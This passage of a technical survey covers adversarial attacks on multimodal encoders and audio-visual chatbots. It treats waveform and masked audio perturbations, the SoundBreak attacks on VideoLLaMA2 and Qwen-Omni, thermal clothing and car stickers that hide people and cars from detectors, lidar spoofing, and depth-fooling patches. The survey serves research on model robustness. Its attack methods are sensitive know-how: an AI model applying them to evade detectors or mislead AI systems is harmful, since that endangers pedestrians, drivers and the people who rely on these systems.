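An attacker can avoid the conversion by optimising the waveform from the start. Let x be the waveform, w the window, and W_bk the weight of frequency k in mel band b. Leaving out small constants, the spectrogram value S for band b in window t is

$$X_{k,t}=\sum_{n=0}^{399} w_n\,x_{160t+n}\,e^{-2\pi i kn/512},\qquad E_{b,t}=\sum_k W_{bk}\,|X_{k,t}|^2,\qquad S_{b,t}=\ln E_{b,t}$$

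Each of these steps has a derivative. Backpropagation already gives the slope of the loss L for every cell, and the chain rule extends it to every sample m of the waveform:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_m}=\sum_{b,t}\frac{\partial L}{\partial S_{b,t}}\cdot\frac{1}{E_{b,t}}\cdot\frac{\partial E_{b,t}}{\partial x_m}$$

PGD then adjusts the samples, and the program recomputes the spectrogram in every round, so the attack only tries changes that a sound can produce. Speech recognition researchers established this kind of optimisation years before these encoders existed. In 2018, for example, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner altered recordings so that a speech-to-text system transcribed them as a sentence the attacker had chosen.

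*SoundBreak* backpropagates the gradient through the addition of the perturbation, the rescaling of the peak volume and the mel filters. For one model, this calculation needed full 32-bit precision to stay stable, and undefined gradient values were set to zero. The factor 1/E may be one source of the instability, since it becomes very large where a cell contains almost no energy.

The same factor makes quiet parts of a recording the easiest to change. Suppose a recording has a faint hum with an amplitude of 0.001 in one band and a loud voice with an amplitude of 0.1 in another, where 1 is the largest value the file can store. Adding an in-phase tone with an amplitude of 0.005 to each band raises the hum by 15.6 dB and the voice by only 0.4 dB. An attack on the spectrogram can instead change both bands by the same number of decibels.

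### What a budget of 0.005 means

Zhang and colleagues used a budget of 0.005 for both encoders, which probably allowed much larger changes on AudioCLIP than on ImageBind. On AudioCLIP's waveforms, the attacker could change quiet passages by 10 dB or more. On ImageBind's spectrograms, the attacker could change each cell by at most 0.2 dB, if the values were scaled as in the earlier example. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also used a single audio budget, 0.01, in tests that covered both encoders. Comparing those results could mislead in the same way unless the attack altered the same representation in both. A fair comparison would optimise waveforms for both encoders.

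A waveform budget can be converted to a sound level. A peak of 0.005 is 20 · log₁₀(0.005), or about −46 dB, relative to full scale. The last column of the table gives a rough playback level, assuming that a full-scale signal reaches 85 dB at the listener's ear.

| Waveform budget | Relative to full scale | Approximate playback level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | −46 dB | 39 dB |
| 0.01 | −40 dB | 45 dB |
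| 0.05 | −26 dB | 59 dB |
| 0.1 | −20 dB | 65 dB |
| 0.3 | −10 dB | 75 dB |
| 1.0 | 0 dB | 85 dB |

At 39 dB, the perturbation is about as loud as the background in a quiet library. A listener in a silent room would probably hear it as a hiss between two spoken words, but might miss it while someone is talking at 60 dB or a car is passing. Whether it is audible also depends on the recording. The perturbation is 26 dB quieter than a loud passage with an amplitude of 0.1, but 14 dB louder than a pause with an amplitude of 0.001.

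### Hiding a perturbation under the recording

Masking occurs when a loud sound makes a quieter one inaudible. It is strongest when the two are close in pitch and occur together, though a loud sound also hides quiet ones just after it and, for a much shorter time, just before it. MP3 compression uses masking to decide which parts of a recording to discard, and attackers use it to decide where to add noise that listeners are unlikely to notice.

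Instead of one limit for the whole recording, the attacker computes a threshold θ for each moment τ and frequency ω, and keeps the perturbation's power below it:

$$\mathrm{PSD}(\delta)_{\tau,\omega}\le\theta_{\tau,\omega}$$

In 2018, Lea Schönherr and colleagues attacked speech recognisers by keeping the perturbation's power spectral density (PSD), its energy at each frequency, below masking thresholds, the levels under which the original audio should hide it. Yao Qin and colleagues developed the method further in 2019. A single limit on the samples had been enough for easier goals, such as confusing speaker verification or changing one word, but it seemed to leave too little room to force a whole sentence. Listeners could still detect perturbations that met the masking thresholds.

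Schwarzer, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, therefore lowered every threshold by another 12 dB, which cuts the permitted power by a factor of 16. They attacked four networks that remove background noise from speech. In each round of PGD, they computed the perturbation's spectrum, reduced every component that exceeded its threshold without changing its phase, and converted the result back to a waveform. The attack took about an hour per recording on one GPU.

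All four networks produced far less intelligible speech under attack, and the output of three was reliably gibberish. The fourth, Full-SubNet+, held up better only because its gradients often grew too large for the optimisation to continue. The attacks worked even on almost noiseless recordings, which have little noise to hide the perturbation. When Schwarzer and colleagues replaced masking with simpler limits on the perturbation, they needed louder perturbations to get the same effect.

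In a listening test, fifteen audio and multimedia researchers understood the attacked recordings reasonably well but heard almost nothing of what the networks recognized in them. When asked to tell attacked clips from the originals, they answered correctly 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Schwarzer and colleagues found no significant difference from chance, using a cautious method that allows for variation between listeners and between clips. A simpler calculation that treats all 180 answers as independent puts 59% about 2.4 standard errors above chance. Some listeners could probably hear the difference in some clips, so the changes are better described as "usually hard to hear" than as "inaudible".

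An attack on an encoder that receives files automatically doesn't need masking, but masking matters when people also listen to the sound. Making an encoder match one text is probably easier than making a speech recogniser output an exact sentence, so a perturbation small enough to be masked should be sufficient. Applying the thresholds of Schwarzer and colleagues to a waveform attack on AudioCLIP would test this.

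Attackers can also avoid suspicion by adding no noise. Yu, Chang and colleagues argued in *SMACK* (2023) that noise kept within a numerical limit still leaves unnatural traces that people recognise and defenders can use. Their attack instead changes properties of the speech itself, such as its rhythm and intonation. The altered recording can differ greatly from the original sample by sample and still sound like ordinary speech, so a perturbation budget is a poor measure of how suspicious it sounds.

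### One perturbation for any clip at any moment

The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for every recording. An attacker who wants to disturb live sound doesn't know what the microphone will pick up next and has to prepare one that works on many recordings. This is a universal perturbation. To find one, the attacker averages the loss over a collection of clips x_i and over random starting times s:

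$$\min_\delta\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_s\big[L\big(f(x_i+\mathrm{shift}_s(\delta))\big)\big]$$

A perturbation optimised for a single starting time may stop working if it is delayed. A delay of even 5 milliseconds moves it by half a window step, so each column of the spectrogram covers a different part of it.

A universal perturbation is harder to hide than one made for a known clip, because it has to stay below the lowest masking threshold among all the recordings at each moment and frequency. Schwarzer and colleagues tried this under conditions that favoured the attacker, with the same background noise and room for all the recordings, and the speech became only slightly less intelligible.

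Universal attacks become much stronger if the attacker accepts an audible sound. *SoundBreak* cites a 2024 attack in which a fixed sound imitated one of the control signals of the speech recogniser Whisper, making it cut its transcripts short. SoundBreak's own perturbations are also universal, with budgets from 0.3 to 1.0 of full scale. The smallest budget is 60 times 0.005, or about 36 dB louder. The perturbation lasts ten seconds and repeats for longer clips, but it always starts when the recording does, so the experiment does not test other start times.

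### Through a loudspeaker and a room

An attack over the air has to survive a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone. The usual simulation describes the room by its impulse response r, the sound that a microphone would record after a single click. Every sample of the perturbation triggers a scaled copy of this response, and the copies add up:

$$(r*\delta)[n]=\sum_k r[k]\,\delta[n-k]$$

Even one echo considerably changes the perturbation that reaches the microphone. A reflection that travels about 3.4 metres farther than the direct sound arrives 10 milliseconds later. If it has half the amplitude of the direct sound, the two add up to 1.5 times the direct sound at 100 Hz, where the delay equals one full cycle. At 150 Hz the delay equals one and a half cycles, so they partly cancel, leaving 0.5 times the direct sound. A perturbation with equal strength at both frequencies therefore reaches the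 microphone 9.5 dB weaker at 150 Hz than at 100 Hz.

An attacker can account for room acoustics when optimising the perturbation. Schwarzer and colleagues applied the same impulse response to the speech, background noise and perturbation, and required the perturbation to be hard to hear after passing through the room. Each threshold then limits the sound in the room rather than the signal sent to the loudspeaker, so the attacker can't simply reduce the components that are too loud. They instead combined an approximate reversal of the room's effect with gradient descent. They also had to relax the masking limit from 12 to 6 dB below the usual thresholds, which left a slight crackling. The attacks still severely impaired every network except Full-SubNet+, including in tests with impulse responses recorded in real rooms.

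These were simulations for particular rooms, and an attacker would have to know the room or optimise over many rooms. An impulse response also leaves out loudspeaker distortion, automatic volume control and the compression that phones apply to speech, each of which could weaken the perturbation. Real playback can still work in some cases. *SoundBreak* cites a 2025 study in which adversarial sound stayed effective despite background noise and reverberation.

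Assuming that the listener and the microphone are in the same place can also mislead. If a loudspeaker is 1 metre from a phone and 4 metres from a person, the sound is about 12 dB weaker at the person's ear, ignoring echoes, so the phone can receive a strong perturbation that the person barely hears. Swapping the positions makes the attack louder at the person's ear than at the phone. In *Room for Error*, Cullen, Marchant and colleagues (2026) simulate over-the-air attacks on a large scale and use separate noise measures for stealth and for the effect on the target system. They argue that researchers have oversimplified the acoustics because digital attacks are hard to move into physical rooms.

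### CLAP and other audio–text encoders

CLAP matches sounds with text directly, so it should be an obvious target. *Few-Shot Contrastive Adaptation for Audio Abuse Detection in Low-Resource Indic Languages* (2026) describes a common version that pairs the audio transformer HTSAT with the text encoder RoBERTa. Training uses the same contrastive loss as CLIP, so the loss used for illusions would work on CLAP without modification.

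The evidence for CLAP mainly concerns ordinary noise. *Drift-Augmented Scoring* (2026) reports that CLAP and its successors M2D-CLAP, Audio Flamingo 2 and GLAP all perform worse on noisy recordings, and proposes adding a correction computed from text to each class's score. These results provide little evidence about deliberate attacks. If the correction depends only on the text, it leaves each score's gradient with respect to the audio unchanged and can only widen or narrow the gap between two classes' scores.

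CLAP would probably fail in much the same way as AudioCLIP, which was also trained on sounds and text. CLAP's preprocessing, which cuts or extends each recording to a fixed length, could make the attack harder, though. If it cuts long recordings at a random point, the attacker has to find a perturbation that works from any starting time, as in the universal attack.

The large drop in LanguageBind's accuracy on ESC-50 doesn't show how the model would perform on altered sound files. The studies that measured this drop give their audio budgets in n/255, the convention for pixels, which suggests that they altered spectrograms. Running the same test on waveforms would take little extra code, since the gradient only has to pass through the mel transform. Reporting the perturbation's loudness relative to each recording, along with the accuracy, would be useful.

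### Sound against intact video

Many newer chatbots receive sound together with video and a written question, so the video could compensate for a corrupted soundtrack. The July 2026 ACL conference version of *SoundBreak* tests this on four such models. The January version gives detailed results for three: VideoLLaMA2, Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni. VideoLLaMA2 passes the output of its audio encoder, BEATs, to a language model without comparing it to text anchors, so the results are only indirect evidence about encoders like CLAP.

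The attack is untargeted and changes only the audio. Starting from a recording of ringing bells, the researchers optimised one perturbation on a whole set of clips, using the model's gradients. They tried six objectives:

- lower the probability of the correct answer;
- lower the cosine between the audio encoder's outputs for the original and altered sound;
- reduce attention to the video, where attention is the weight that the language model gives to each part of its input;
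- increase attention to the audio;
- make the pattern of attention random;
- change the language model's internal values in every layer.

A combined attack weights all six equally. The table shows the results for VideoLLaMA2, with perturbations optimised on AVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday videos. The success rate is the percentage of originally correct answers that became wrong. The questions in Music-AVQA are about musical performances, and the task in AVSD is to describe a scene.

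| Objective | AVQA | Music-AVQA | AVSD | LPIPS | SI-SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 10.27 | 10.74 | 50.43 | 0.22 | −11.48 dB |
| Audio encoder | 89.12 | 12.92 | 57.03 | 0.08 | −1.77 dB |
| Less attention to video | 18.72 | 7.94 | 49.34 | 0.07 | −1.02 dB |
| More attention to audio | 56.21 | 9.81 | 43.85 | 0.06 | 0.33 dB |
| Random attention | 17.24 | 9.81 | 45.67 | 0.06 | 0.05 dB |
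| Internal values | 15.13 | 10.28 | 41.53 | 0.06 | 0.56 dB |
| Combined | 96.03 | 13.80 | 59.48 | 0.14 | −6.23 dB |

On AVQA, the combined attack reduced the model's accuracy from 95.6% to 3.9%, although the video and the question were unchanged. This is worse than guessing among ten options, so the altered sound must have steered the model away from answers it could otherwise find. The model still used the video. Its average attention score for video fell only from 15.5 to 13.3, while the score for audio rose from 9.0 to 29.2. Its confidence in its answers fell only from 0.93 to 0.85, so checking for low confidence would not reliably reveal the attack.

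On Music-AVQA, the same perturbation lowered accuracy only from 80.7% to 75.0%. The model may have relied on the video instead, or the perturbation may have had little effect on music. The second explanation seems more likely, because an encoder attack optimised on Music-AVQA succeeded on 89% of that dataset but only 2% of AVQA. On AVSD, where another language model graded the free-form answers, even the weakest objective turned 42% of correct descriptions into wrong ones. Loud noise or ordinary variation between answers could account for much of that figure. Replacing the soundtrack with silence, or adding the original bells without optimisation, would help separate these effects.

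*SoundBreak* concludes that attacks on the audio encoder are the most effective, but the ranking depends heavily on how long the optimisation runs. The attack on the correct answer reached a success rate of only 10% after 300,000 steps on 2,000 clips. With 10,000 clips and 500,000 steps it reached 93%, more than the encoder attack in the table. In other runs of 200,000 steps, the success rate rose from 64% with 1,000 clips to 79% with 10,000, then fell to 2% with 20,000. The researchers also found the results sensitive to the random starting conditions, so a single run per objective is not enough to establish which stage of the model is weakest.

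The perturbations are loud enough to hear. SI-SNR compares the energy of the original sound with the energy of everything added to it, and at 0 dB the two are equal. The encoder attack, at −1.77 dB, adds 1.5 times the energy of the recording, and the combined attack adds 4.2 times. LPIPS, for which lower values mean greater similarity, comes from research on images. The researchers applied it to pictures of the spectrograms, so it does not measure what people hear. The abstract describes attacks with LPIPS of at most 0.08 and SI-SNR of at least 0 dB as having low perceptual distortion. The best attack in the table that meets both conditions succeeds on 56% of the AVQA questions, compared with the headline figure of 96%.

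Loudness alone doesn't explain the encoder attack's success. The attack changed 89% of the AVQA answers, while a much louder perturbation aimed at the correct answer, which added 14 times the energy of the recording, changed only 10%.

Other models were much harder to fool. White-box attacks on the correct answer succeeded on 5.1% of questions with Qwen2.5-Omni and 4.4% with Qwen3-Omni. When the researchers applied perturbations made for one of the three models to another, the success rates ranged from 1.1% to 4.6%. This was a poor test of transfer because the attack objective hardly worked even on the model used to optimise the perturbations. The encoder attack gives somewhat better evidence. It lowered the cosine between original and altered sounds to 0.50 on VideoLLaMA2's encoder, while the cosines on the Qwen encoders stayed at 0.70 or higher. The cosine fell to 0.62 on PANNs, an unrelated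 sound classifier, perhaps because noise this loud changes the output of any audio encoder.

Whisper also failed on the loudest perturbations, and *SoundBreak* attributes this to the amount of distortion. The paper's table only partly supports that explanation, and the kind of distortion evidently matters too. The encoder attack succeeded on Whisper 97% of the time, compared with 67% for the combined attack, although the combined attack was louder and had the higher LPIPS score.

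The ACL version adds simulated rooms and reports that the perturbations remain effective after passing through them. This is plausible for perturbations as loud as the recording itself, since echoes would not make them faint. The result does not show that a perturbation too quiet to notice would also survive.

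## Physical attacks on thermal cameras and depth sensors

Most physical attacks on thermal cameras try to hide people or cars from object detectors, and most physical attacks on depth systems try to corrupt measured or estimated distances. These attacks show which changes an attacker can make in the physical world, but not how often an encoder such as LanguageBind's would fail, because the systems they target don't compare embeddings with text anchors. The digital tests let the attacker set every pixel separately, and few of the resulting patterns correspond to anything a person could wear or build. One thermal study from 2026 does try a physical attack on models that match infrared images with text.

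### What a thermal camera records

The radiation that reaches a thermal camera from an opaque surface has two parts. The surface emits some of it and reflects the rest from its surroundings:

$$M = e\,\sigma T^4 + (1-e)\,\sigma T_r^4$$

Here T is the temperature of the surface and T_r is the temperature of the surroundings it reflects, both in kelvin, and σ is a physical constant. The emissivity e, between 0 and 1, measures how well the material emits heat. The formula covers all wavelengths, so it is approximate for a camera that detects a limited band.

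A printed colour pattern mostly vanishes in a thermal image, because common inks have the same temperature as the cloth beneath them and about the same emissivity. An attacker has to change the surface's temperature or emissivity instead.

Changing a surface's emissivity can be a very effective attack. *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the emissivity of aluminium as about 0.1 and that of a car's surface as about 0.8. (Its first author, Xiaopei Zhu, also led the other thermal studies by a Zhu in this section, but did not work on LanguageBind.) Suppose a car bonnet and an aluminium sticker on it are both at 30 °C and reflect a clear sky at −20 °C. A camera that assumes an emissivity of 1 would read the paint as 22 °C and the sticker as −14 °C. In a garage with walls at 20 °C, it would read them as 28 °C and 21 °C. The sticker's contrast with the paint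 drops from about 35 degrees to 7 solely because the surroundings are warmer.

### Heaters, insulation and metal film

The earliest of these attacks added heat. In *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2021) mounted small bulbs on a board that a person carries. In simulation, the pattern reduced the average precision of the detector YOLOv3 by 64%, compared with 30% for a blank board of the same size. Average precision combines how many people a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. The physical board also fooled YOLOv3, but it works only from a narrow range of angles, usually the front. *Adversarial Infrared Geometry* (2024) points out that carrying lit bulbs is also conspicuous.

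Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Infrared Invisible Clothing*, replaced the bulbs with aerogel, a lightweight insulating material that blocks body heat, so it looks dark to the camera. They designed a pattern of 20 by 20 cells, each either insulated or not. Gradient descent can't optimise this yes-or-no choice directly, so they gave each cell a probability of being insulated and used a smooth approximation of the choice. The pattern repeats across the cloth, and they randomly cropped and warped it during optimisation so that the attack would work whichever part of the shirt was visible.

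Five volunteers turned in place 3, 5 and 7 metres from the camera while wearing ordinary clothes, the optimised shirt, a shirt with a random pattern, or a fully insulated shirt. The optimised shirt reduced the detector's average precision by 64.6%, and the fully insulated shirt reduced it by 22.8%. The arrangement of warm and cold areas therefore matters more than hiding body heat.

A later design needs less material and looks like ordinary clothing. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a thin coat with 36 aerogel squares, each 6 centimetres wide, fixed inside it. The researchers chose the squares' positions and angles on a 3D model of a clothed person, whose surface they built from real infrared photographs. During optimisation, they slightly shifted and rotated the squares, varied the brightness, and switched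 between infrared textures recorded by day and night, indoors and outdoors. They used this method, called expectation over transformation, to look for a pattern that works on average across many conditions.

The squares are invisible to the eye, but the camera still shows their pattern. Zhu, Huang and colleagues attribute this to infrared radiation penetrating the cloth. Most fabrics let little long-wave infrared through, so a more likely explanation is that the squares keep body heat from reaching parts of the outer layer, leaving those parts cooler.

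The car stickers are aluminium film 0.08 millimetres thick, and they change emissivity rather than temperature. Zhu, Liu and colleagues tested them on two real Mercedes cars. The table compares the results with controls. The figures for the shirt are percentage reductions in average precision, and those for the coat and the cars are the percentage of people or cars that the detector missed.

| Test | Detector | Optimised pattern | Random pattern | No pattern |
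|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerogel shirt | YOLOv3 | 64.6 | 28.3 | 4.0 |
| Aerogel coat, indoors | YOLOv9 | 80.1 | 26.5 | 7.1 |
| Aerogel coat, outdoors | YOLOv9 | 76.9 | 23.0 | 8.4 |
| Aluminium car stickers | Faster R-CNN | 91.5 | 6.2 | 0.7 |

The large difference between optimised and random patterns is good evidence that these attacks exploit the detectors rather than merely covering part of the target. In the coat test, though, "missed" means only that no matching detection had a confidence of at least 0.7, so the detector may still have registered the person with lower confidence.

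When the wearer faced the camera, the shirt succeeded in more than 80% of frames from 3 to 7 metres and the coat in more than 78% from 3 to 8 metres. Both worked much less well farther away. Crossing the arms while standing lowered the coat's success rate from 81% to 61% because the arms covered squares on the chest. In weather above 30 °C, the aerogel gets almost as warm as the body, so the pattern fades in the thermal image.

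The patterns also work less well on detectors they were not made for. The coat made for YOLOv9 hid people from DINO, a transformer-based detector, in only 19% of images. A coat optimised against three other detectors at once, including one with transformers, hid people from DINO in 57%. These results matter for the encoders discussed here, which are also transformers. The car stickers fooled six unseen detectors in 73% to 96% of cases, but those tests used rendered cars.

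Some designs combine hot and cold areas or change with the scene. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) describes a wearable block with hot and cold regions. In *AdvDyn*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a panel of 6 by 4 cells whose emissivity changes when a voltage is applied, so the wearer can switch patterns between settings such as a street and woodland. A fixed pattern succeeded in 77% of physical tests on average. The switching panel reached "up to" 91.55% in complex environments, but this is a best case and can't be fairly compared with the fixed pattern's average.

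### A cold patch against infrared versions of CLIP

In *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities*, Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026) applied a physical thermal attack to models that compare images with text. They adapted four CLIP-type models to infrared with LoRA and a contrastive loss, using infrared images generated from photographs. LanguageBind's thermal encoder was made in a similar way, so this is the closest evidence of how a physical attack would affect it. Each model labelled an image with one of 80 object names by cosine similarity, and the attack succeeded if a person received any label other than "person".

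The patch is a grid of connected curved lines. For a person 1.75 metres tall it measures 44 centimetres across, with lines just under 2 centimetres wide. The attacker needs the encoder's embeddings but not its gradients. The method first collects the embeddings of ordinary infrared images of people and finds the main directions in which they vary, for instance with pose or distance. It then searches for a patch that moves the embeddings away from all those directions, by maximising

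$$r = \lVert (I - UU^{\top})(z' - \mu)\rVert^2$$

where z′ is the embedding of a patched image, μ the average embedding of the ordinary images, and the columns of U the main directions. A change that merely resembles a new pose scores close to zero. A second term rewards patches that change which images lie close to one another. The loss contains no text, so the attacker can't choose the new label. In the published examples, people became zebras, giraffes, elephants and frisbees.

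When added digitally, the patch fooled the adapted OpenAI CLIP model on 94% of images, OpenCLIP on 62%, EVA-CLIP on 48% and Meta-CLIP on 34%. A patch with randomly arranged lines fooled them on at most 5%. So the attack needs a particular arrangement of lines, although "zebra" suggests the encoder was partly responding to visible stripes.

For the physical test, Hu and colleagues attached cold material that stays at 24 °C to a person's inner garment and covered it with an outer one. They filmed the wearer at 6.2 to 11.0 metres indoors and 7.8 to 12.6 metres outdoors. The attack succeeded in 70.76% of the indoor frames and 73.96% of the outdoor ones. They sampled three frames per second from 80 to 90 seconds of video per scene, so each rate comes from at most about 270 frames, many of them nearly identical. The slightly higher outdoor rate could easily be due to chance, though Hu and colleagues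 suggest that more complex backgrounds helped the attack.

The paper gives no error rate for the same wearer without a patch or with a random one. That comparison is especially important because the model was trained on generated infrared images and may mislabel real thermal video even without an attack. In the digital test, Hu and colleagues kept only images that the model already recognised as people. The physical figures are also for the adapted OpenAI model, which was the easiest of the four to fool.

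Clothing could therefore plausibly fool LanguageBind's thermal encoder, but how often it would do so is unknown. LanguageBind builds on OpenCLIP, and a patch made for OpenAI's CLIP model fooled the OpenCLIP version on only 15% of images, so an attacker would probably have to optimise the patch on LanguageBind itself. A simple first test would be to run the existing videos through its thermal encoder, along with footage of the same people without patches.

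Other 2026 attacks on infrared vision–language models stay closer to the digital setting. *InfraQR* places a QR-like pattern at the edge of the image and describes it as digital. *AirflowAttack* models its disturbances on a physical phenomenon, but that doesn't mean anyone could produce the required pattern with warm air.

### Interfering with active depth sensors

How to attack a depth map depends on how the system obtains it. Some sensors send out light and measure what returns, stereo systems compare two camera images, and depth networks estimate distances from a single image.

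A time-of-flight sensor, such as most lidars, sends out a laser pulse and measures the time t until the echo returns. The distance is

$$d = \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

where c is the speed of light, so an error of one nanosecond shifts a point by 15 centimetres. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) explains that the basic sensor can't distinguish its own echo from any other light that arrives while it is listening. A false pulse that arrives before the real echo can create a nearer point. A rapid train of pulses can mask the echo and delete the point, and with enough missing points a pedestrian disappears. Some lidars vary the timing of their pulses to recognise their own echoes, but adaptive attacks remain effective against them.

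An attacker can also record the sensor's pulse and send it back from another place, which *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) calls a relaying attack. The relayed pulse has the same shape as the original, but the attacker still has to time it correctly.

*D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) measures how much injected points can mislead a vehicle about its own position. The older attack, already demonstrated in the real world, injects a fixed, curved wall 50 metres away that fills 80 degrees of the view. The new attack injects points that change over time, at distances of 1 to 50 metres within the same 80 degrees. Across three positioning programs, the new attack succeeded in 87.2% of cases on average, compared with 22.8% for the fixed wall.

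These percentages describe errors in the vehicle's estimated position. A positioning program relies on consistent movement between scans, while a depth encoder processes a single depth map. A fixed false wall could therefore change the encoder's output even if it didn't affect the positioning program.

Lidar attacks also say little about the sensor behind NYU-D, the depth benchmark for ImageBind and LanguageBind. NYU-D's creators recorded it with the first Microsoft Kinect, which uses structured light. It projects a known pattern of infrared dots and calculates distance from how far the dots appear shifted:

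$$Z = \frac{f\,b}{s}$$

where f is the focal length in pixels, b the distance between projector and camera, and s the shift in pixels. With f = 580 and b = 7.5 centimetres, roughly the Kinect's values, a chair at 2.5 metres produces a shift of 17.4 pixels. Increasing the shift by one pixel would bring the chair to 2.36 metres.

An attacker would have to make the sensor accept false dots in the right places to produce that error. Flooding the scene with infrared light is much easier. Strong sunlight has the same effect, which is why such sensors work poorly outdoors. Flooding mostly leaves holes in the depth map, so it is better suited to causing any wrong answer than to causing a specific one, such as making the map of a kitchen match "bathroom".

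### Misleading stereo matching

A stereo system uses the same formula, with a second camera in place of the projector. It has to match each point in the left image to the corresponding point in the right image, and an attacker can try to cause a wrong match.

Repeated patterns make stereo depth ambiguous even without a neural network. With two cameras half a metre apart and a focal length of 700 pixels, a car at 20 metres appears shifted by 17.5 pixels between the two images. If someone paints the car with vertical stripes that repeat every 5 pixels in the image, shifts of 12.5 and 22.5 pixels fit the stripes equally well, which correspond to distances of 28 and 15.6 metres. A modern stereo network uses the car's outline and surroundings to decide between such matches, so an attacker needs a pattern that also misleads the network.

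*Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) optimises a texture that covers a whole three-dimensional object, using a loss designed to merge the object with its background. Each optimisation step renders the textured object from the left and right cameras' viewpoints and adds the matching backgrounds. Earlier attacks used flat patches and created the right view by shifting the left one sideways. This is accurate only for a flat surface facing the cameras, because on a curved car door each camera sees the pattern at a slightly different angle and the shift varies from point to point.

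The paper reports that its texture works across many viewpoints. The calculation needs the spacing and focal length of the two cameras, so an attacker who doesn't know them would have to optimise over several likely values.

### Patterns that fool estimated depth

The third route is the easiest to carry out because it needs only a printer. A depth network that works from a single colour image has to infer distance from cues such as size, perspective and shading, which a printed pattern can disturb. *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks* (2020) claims to present the first physical attack of this kind, using a printed pattern placed in the scene. The attack changed the estimated depth mainly around the pattern.

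Later attacks spread the error over the whole object. *SAAM* (2023) reports a mean depth error of almost 60%, with nearly all of the target region affected. In *Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) optimised the patch's shape and position as well as its content, using a loss that rewards errors outside the patch. With a patch area of one ninth, they report an average error of 18 metres on a car, with more than 98% of its area affected.

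Printed patterns have no such effect on a lidar or structured-light sensor, which measures the paper's real position. The threat to a text-aligned encoder therefore depends on where its depth maps come from. LanguageBind and DeepSight were trained on estimated maps, and a developer with only an ordinary camera would naturally run them on estimated maps too. *Detecting Generated-Depth Injection Attacks on RGB-D Place Authentication* (2026) mentions a common case, Google's augmented-reality software ARCore, which estimates depth on phones without a time-of-flight sensor.

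In such a system, the attacker can optimise the colour pattern directly for the wrong text. If D(I) is the depth map that the network estimates from image I, and m is the gap between the right and wrong anchors, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_I\, m = J_D(I)^{\top}\,\nabla_D\, m$$

where J_D contains the slope of every depth value with respect to every colour value. The attacker needs both networks, or good substitutes for them. Someone who has only the depth network can still try to remove an object from the map and hope that the encoder stops recognising the scene.

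The resulting errors can be far larger than the perturbation budgets in digital tests. LanguageBind scales depth so that its 10-metre maximum has a value of 1.0. A 60% error on a chair at 2.5 metres therefore changes its value by 0.15, or about 38/255. If a car 5 metres away appears 18 metres farther, its value rises from 0.5 to 1.0, a change of about 127/255. However, these attacks change only one object, and an encoder that recognises a room by its overall layout might still recognise it.

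An attacker may not need optimisation. A depth network shown a large poster of a bathroom will probably estimate the depth of the pictured bathroom, while an active sensor would measure a flat sheet. The encoder would then receive a fairly ordinary depth map of a bathroom from the network, so robustness to unusual perturbations would not help.

An attacker who controls the device can replace the sensor's depth map with an estimated one. *Detecting Generated-Depth Injection Attacks on RGB-D Place Authentication* studies this attack on a system that verifies where a user is. The attacker runs the depth model Marigold on the colour image and inserts the result after the sensor takes its measurement. Marigold gives only relative depth, so the attacker also has to guess the scale in metres. The attack is digital, and hardware that protects the whole path from the sensor onwards would prevent it.

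### What limits a physical perturbation

A physical attacker can usually change pixels by much more than ε = 8/255, but has far less control over detail. In a thermal image spanning a 40 °C range, a 24 °C patch on 32 °C clothing changes the pixels by 0.2, or 51/255. The coat's 36 squares have only 108 adjustable numbers (two coordinates and an angle each), compared with the 50,176 separate pixels available to a digital attacker.

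The first-order formula for the gap shows what this costs. If a patch shifts every pixel in a region R by the same amount c, the gap changes by roughly

$$c\sum_{i\in R}\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i}$$

Because the patch shifts every pixel in the region by the same amount, positive and negative slopes cancel, whereas a digital attacker can move each pixel in its own best direction. Suppose the region has 400 pixels with equally steep slopes and random signs. The sum is then typically 20 times one slope, so a shift of 0.2 changes the gap by 4 slopes. A digital attacker limited to 8/255 per pixel can change the gap by 12.5 slopes, with less than a sixth of the shift per pixel. Optimising the patch's position helps because it finds regions where most slopes have the same sign. The formula is only a rough guide for shifts this large.

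**Spreading heat.** A heated or cooled spot also warms or cools the material around it. For a thin sheet, the temperature difference fades over a distance of about

$$\ell = \sqrt{\frac{k\,d}{h}}$$

where k is the material's thermal conductivity, d its thickness and h the rate at which it loses heat to the air. With typical values, this gives about 2 millimetres for cloth 1 millimetre thick and 6 centimetres for a car's steel panel. A heater can therefore produce fairly sharp edges on clothing but only broad, smooth patches on a car. Aluminium film avoids the problem because its edge is a change in emissivity, not temperature. As Chen and colleagues note, however, such materials offer only two or three brightness levels, while an optimiser works with continuous values.

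The thermal camera in the shirt test has a coarse resolution of 640 by 480 pixels, many more than some thermal cameras have but far fewer than an ordinary phone camera. With a 25-degree lens, a 6-centimetre square 7 metres away is about 12 pixels wide. If the whole image is then shrunk to LanguageBind's 224-pixel input size, the square is about 6 pixels wide, less than half the width of one of the encoder's 14-pixel patches. This step removes detail that matters in a digital attack. Cropping the image around the person first would preserve more of it, so the preprocessing affects how well an attack works at a distance.

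Some thermal cameras automatically scale their brightness range to the hottest and coldest points in view. In a scene from 10 to 35 °C, a person 12 °C warmer than the background differs from it by 0.48 of the range. If someone adds a bulb at 80 °C and the camera scales linearly, this contrast falls to 0.17, even if the bulb is far from the person. Many cameras use other scaling methods that reduce this effect.

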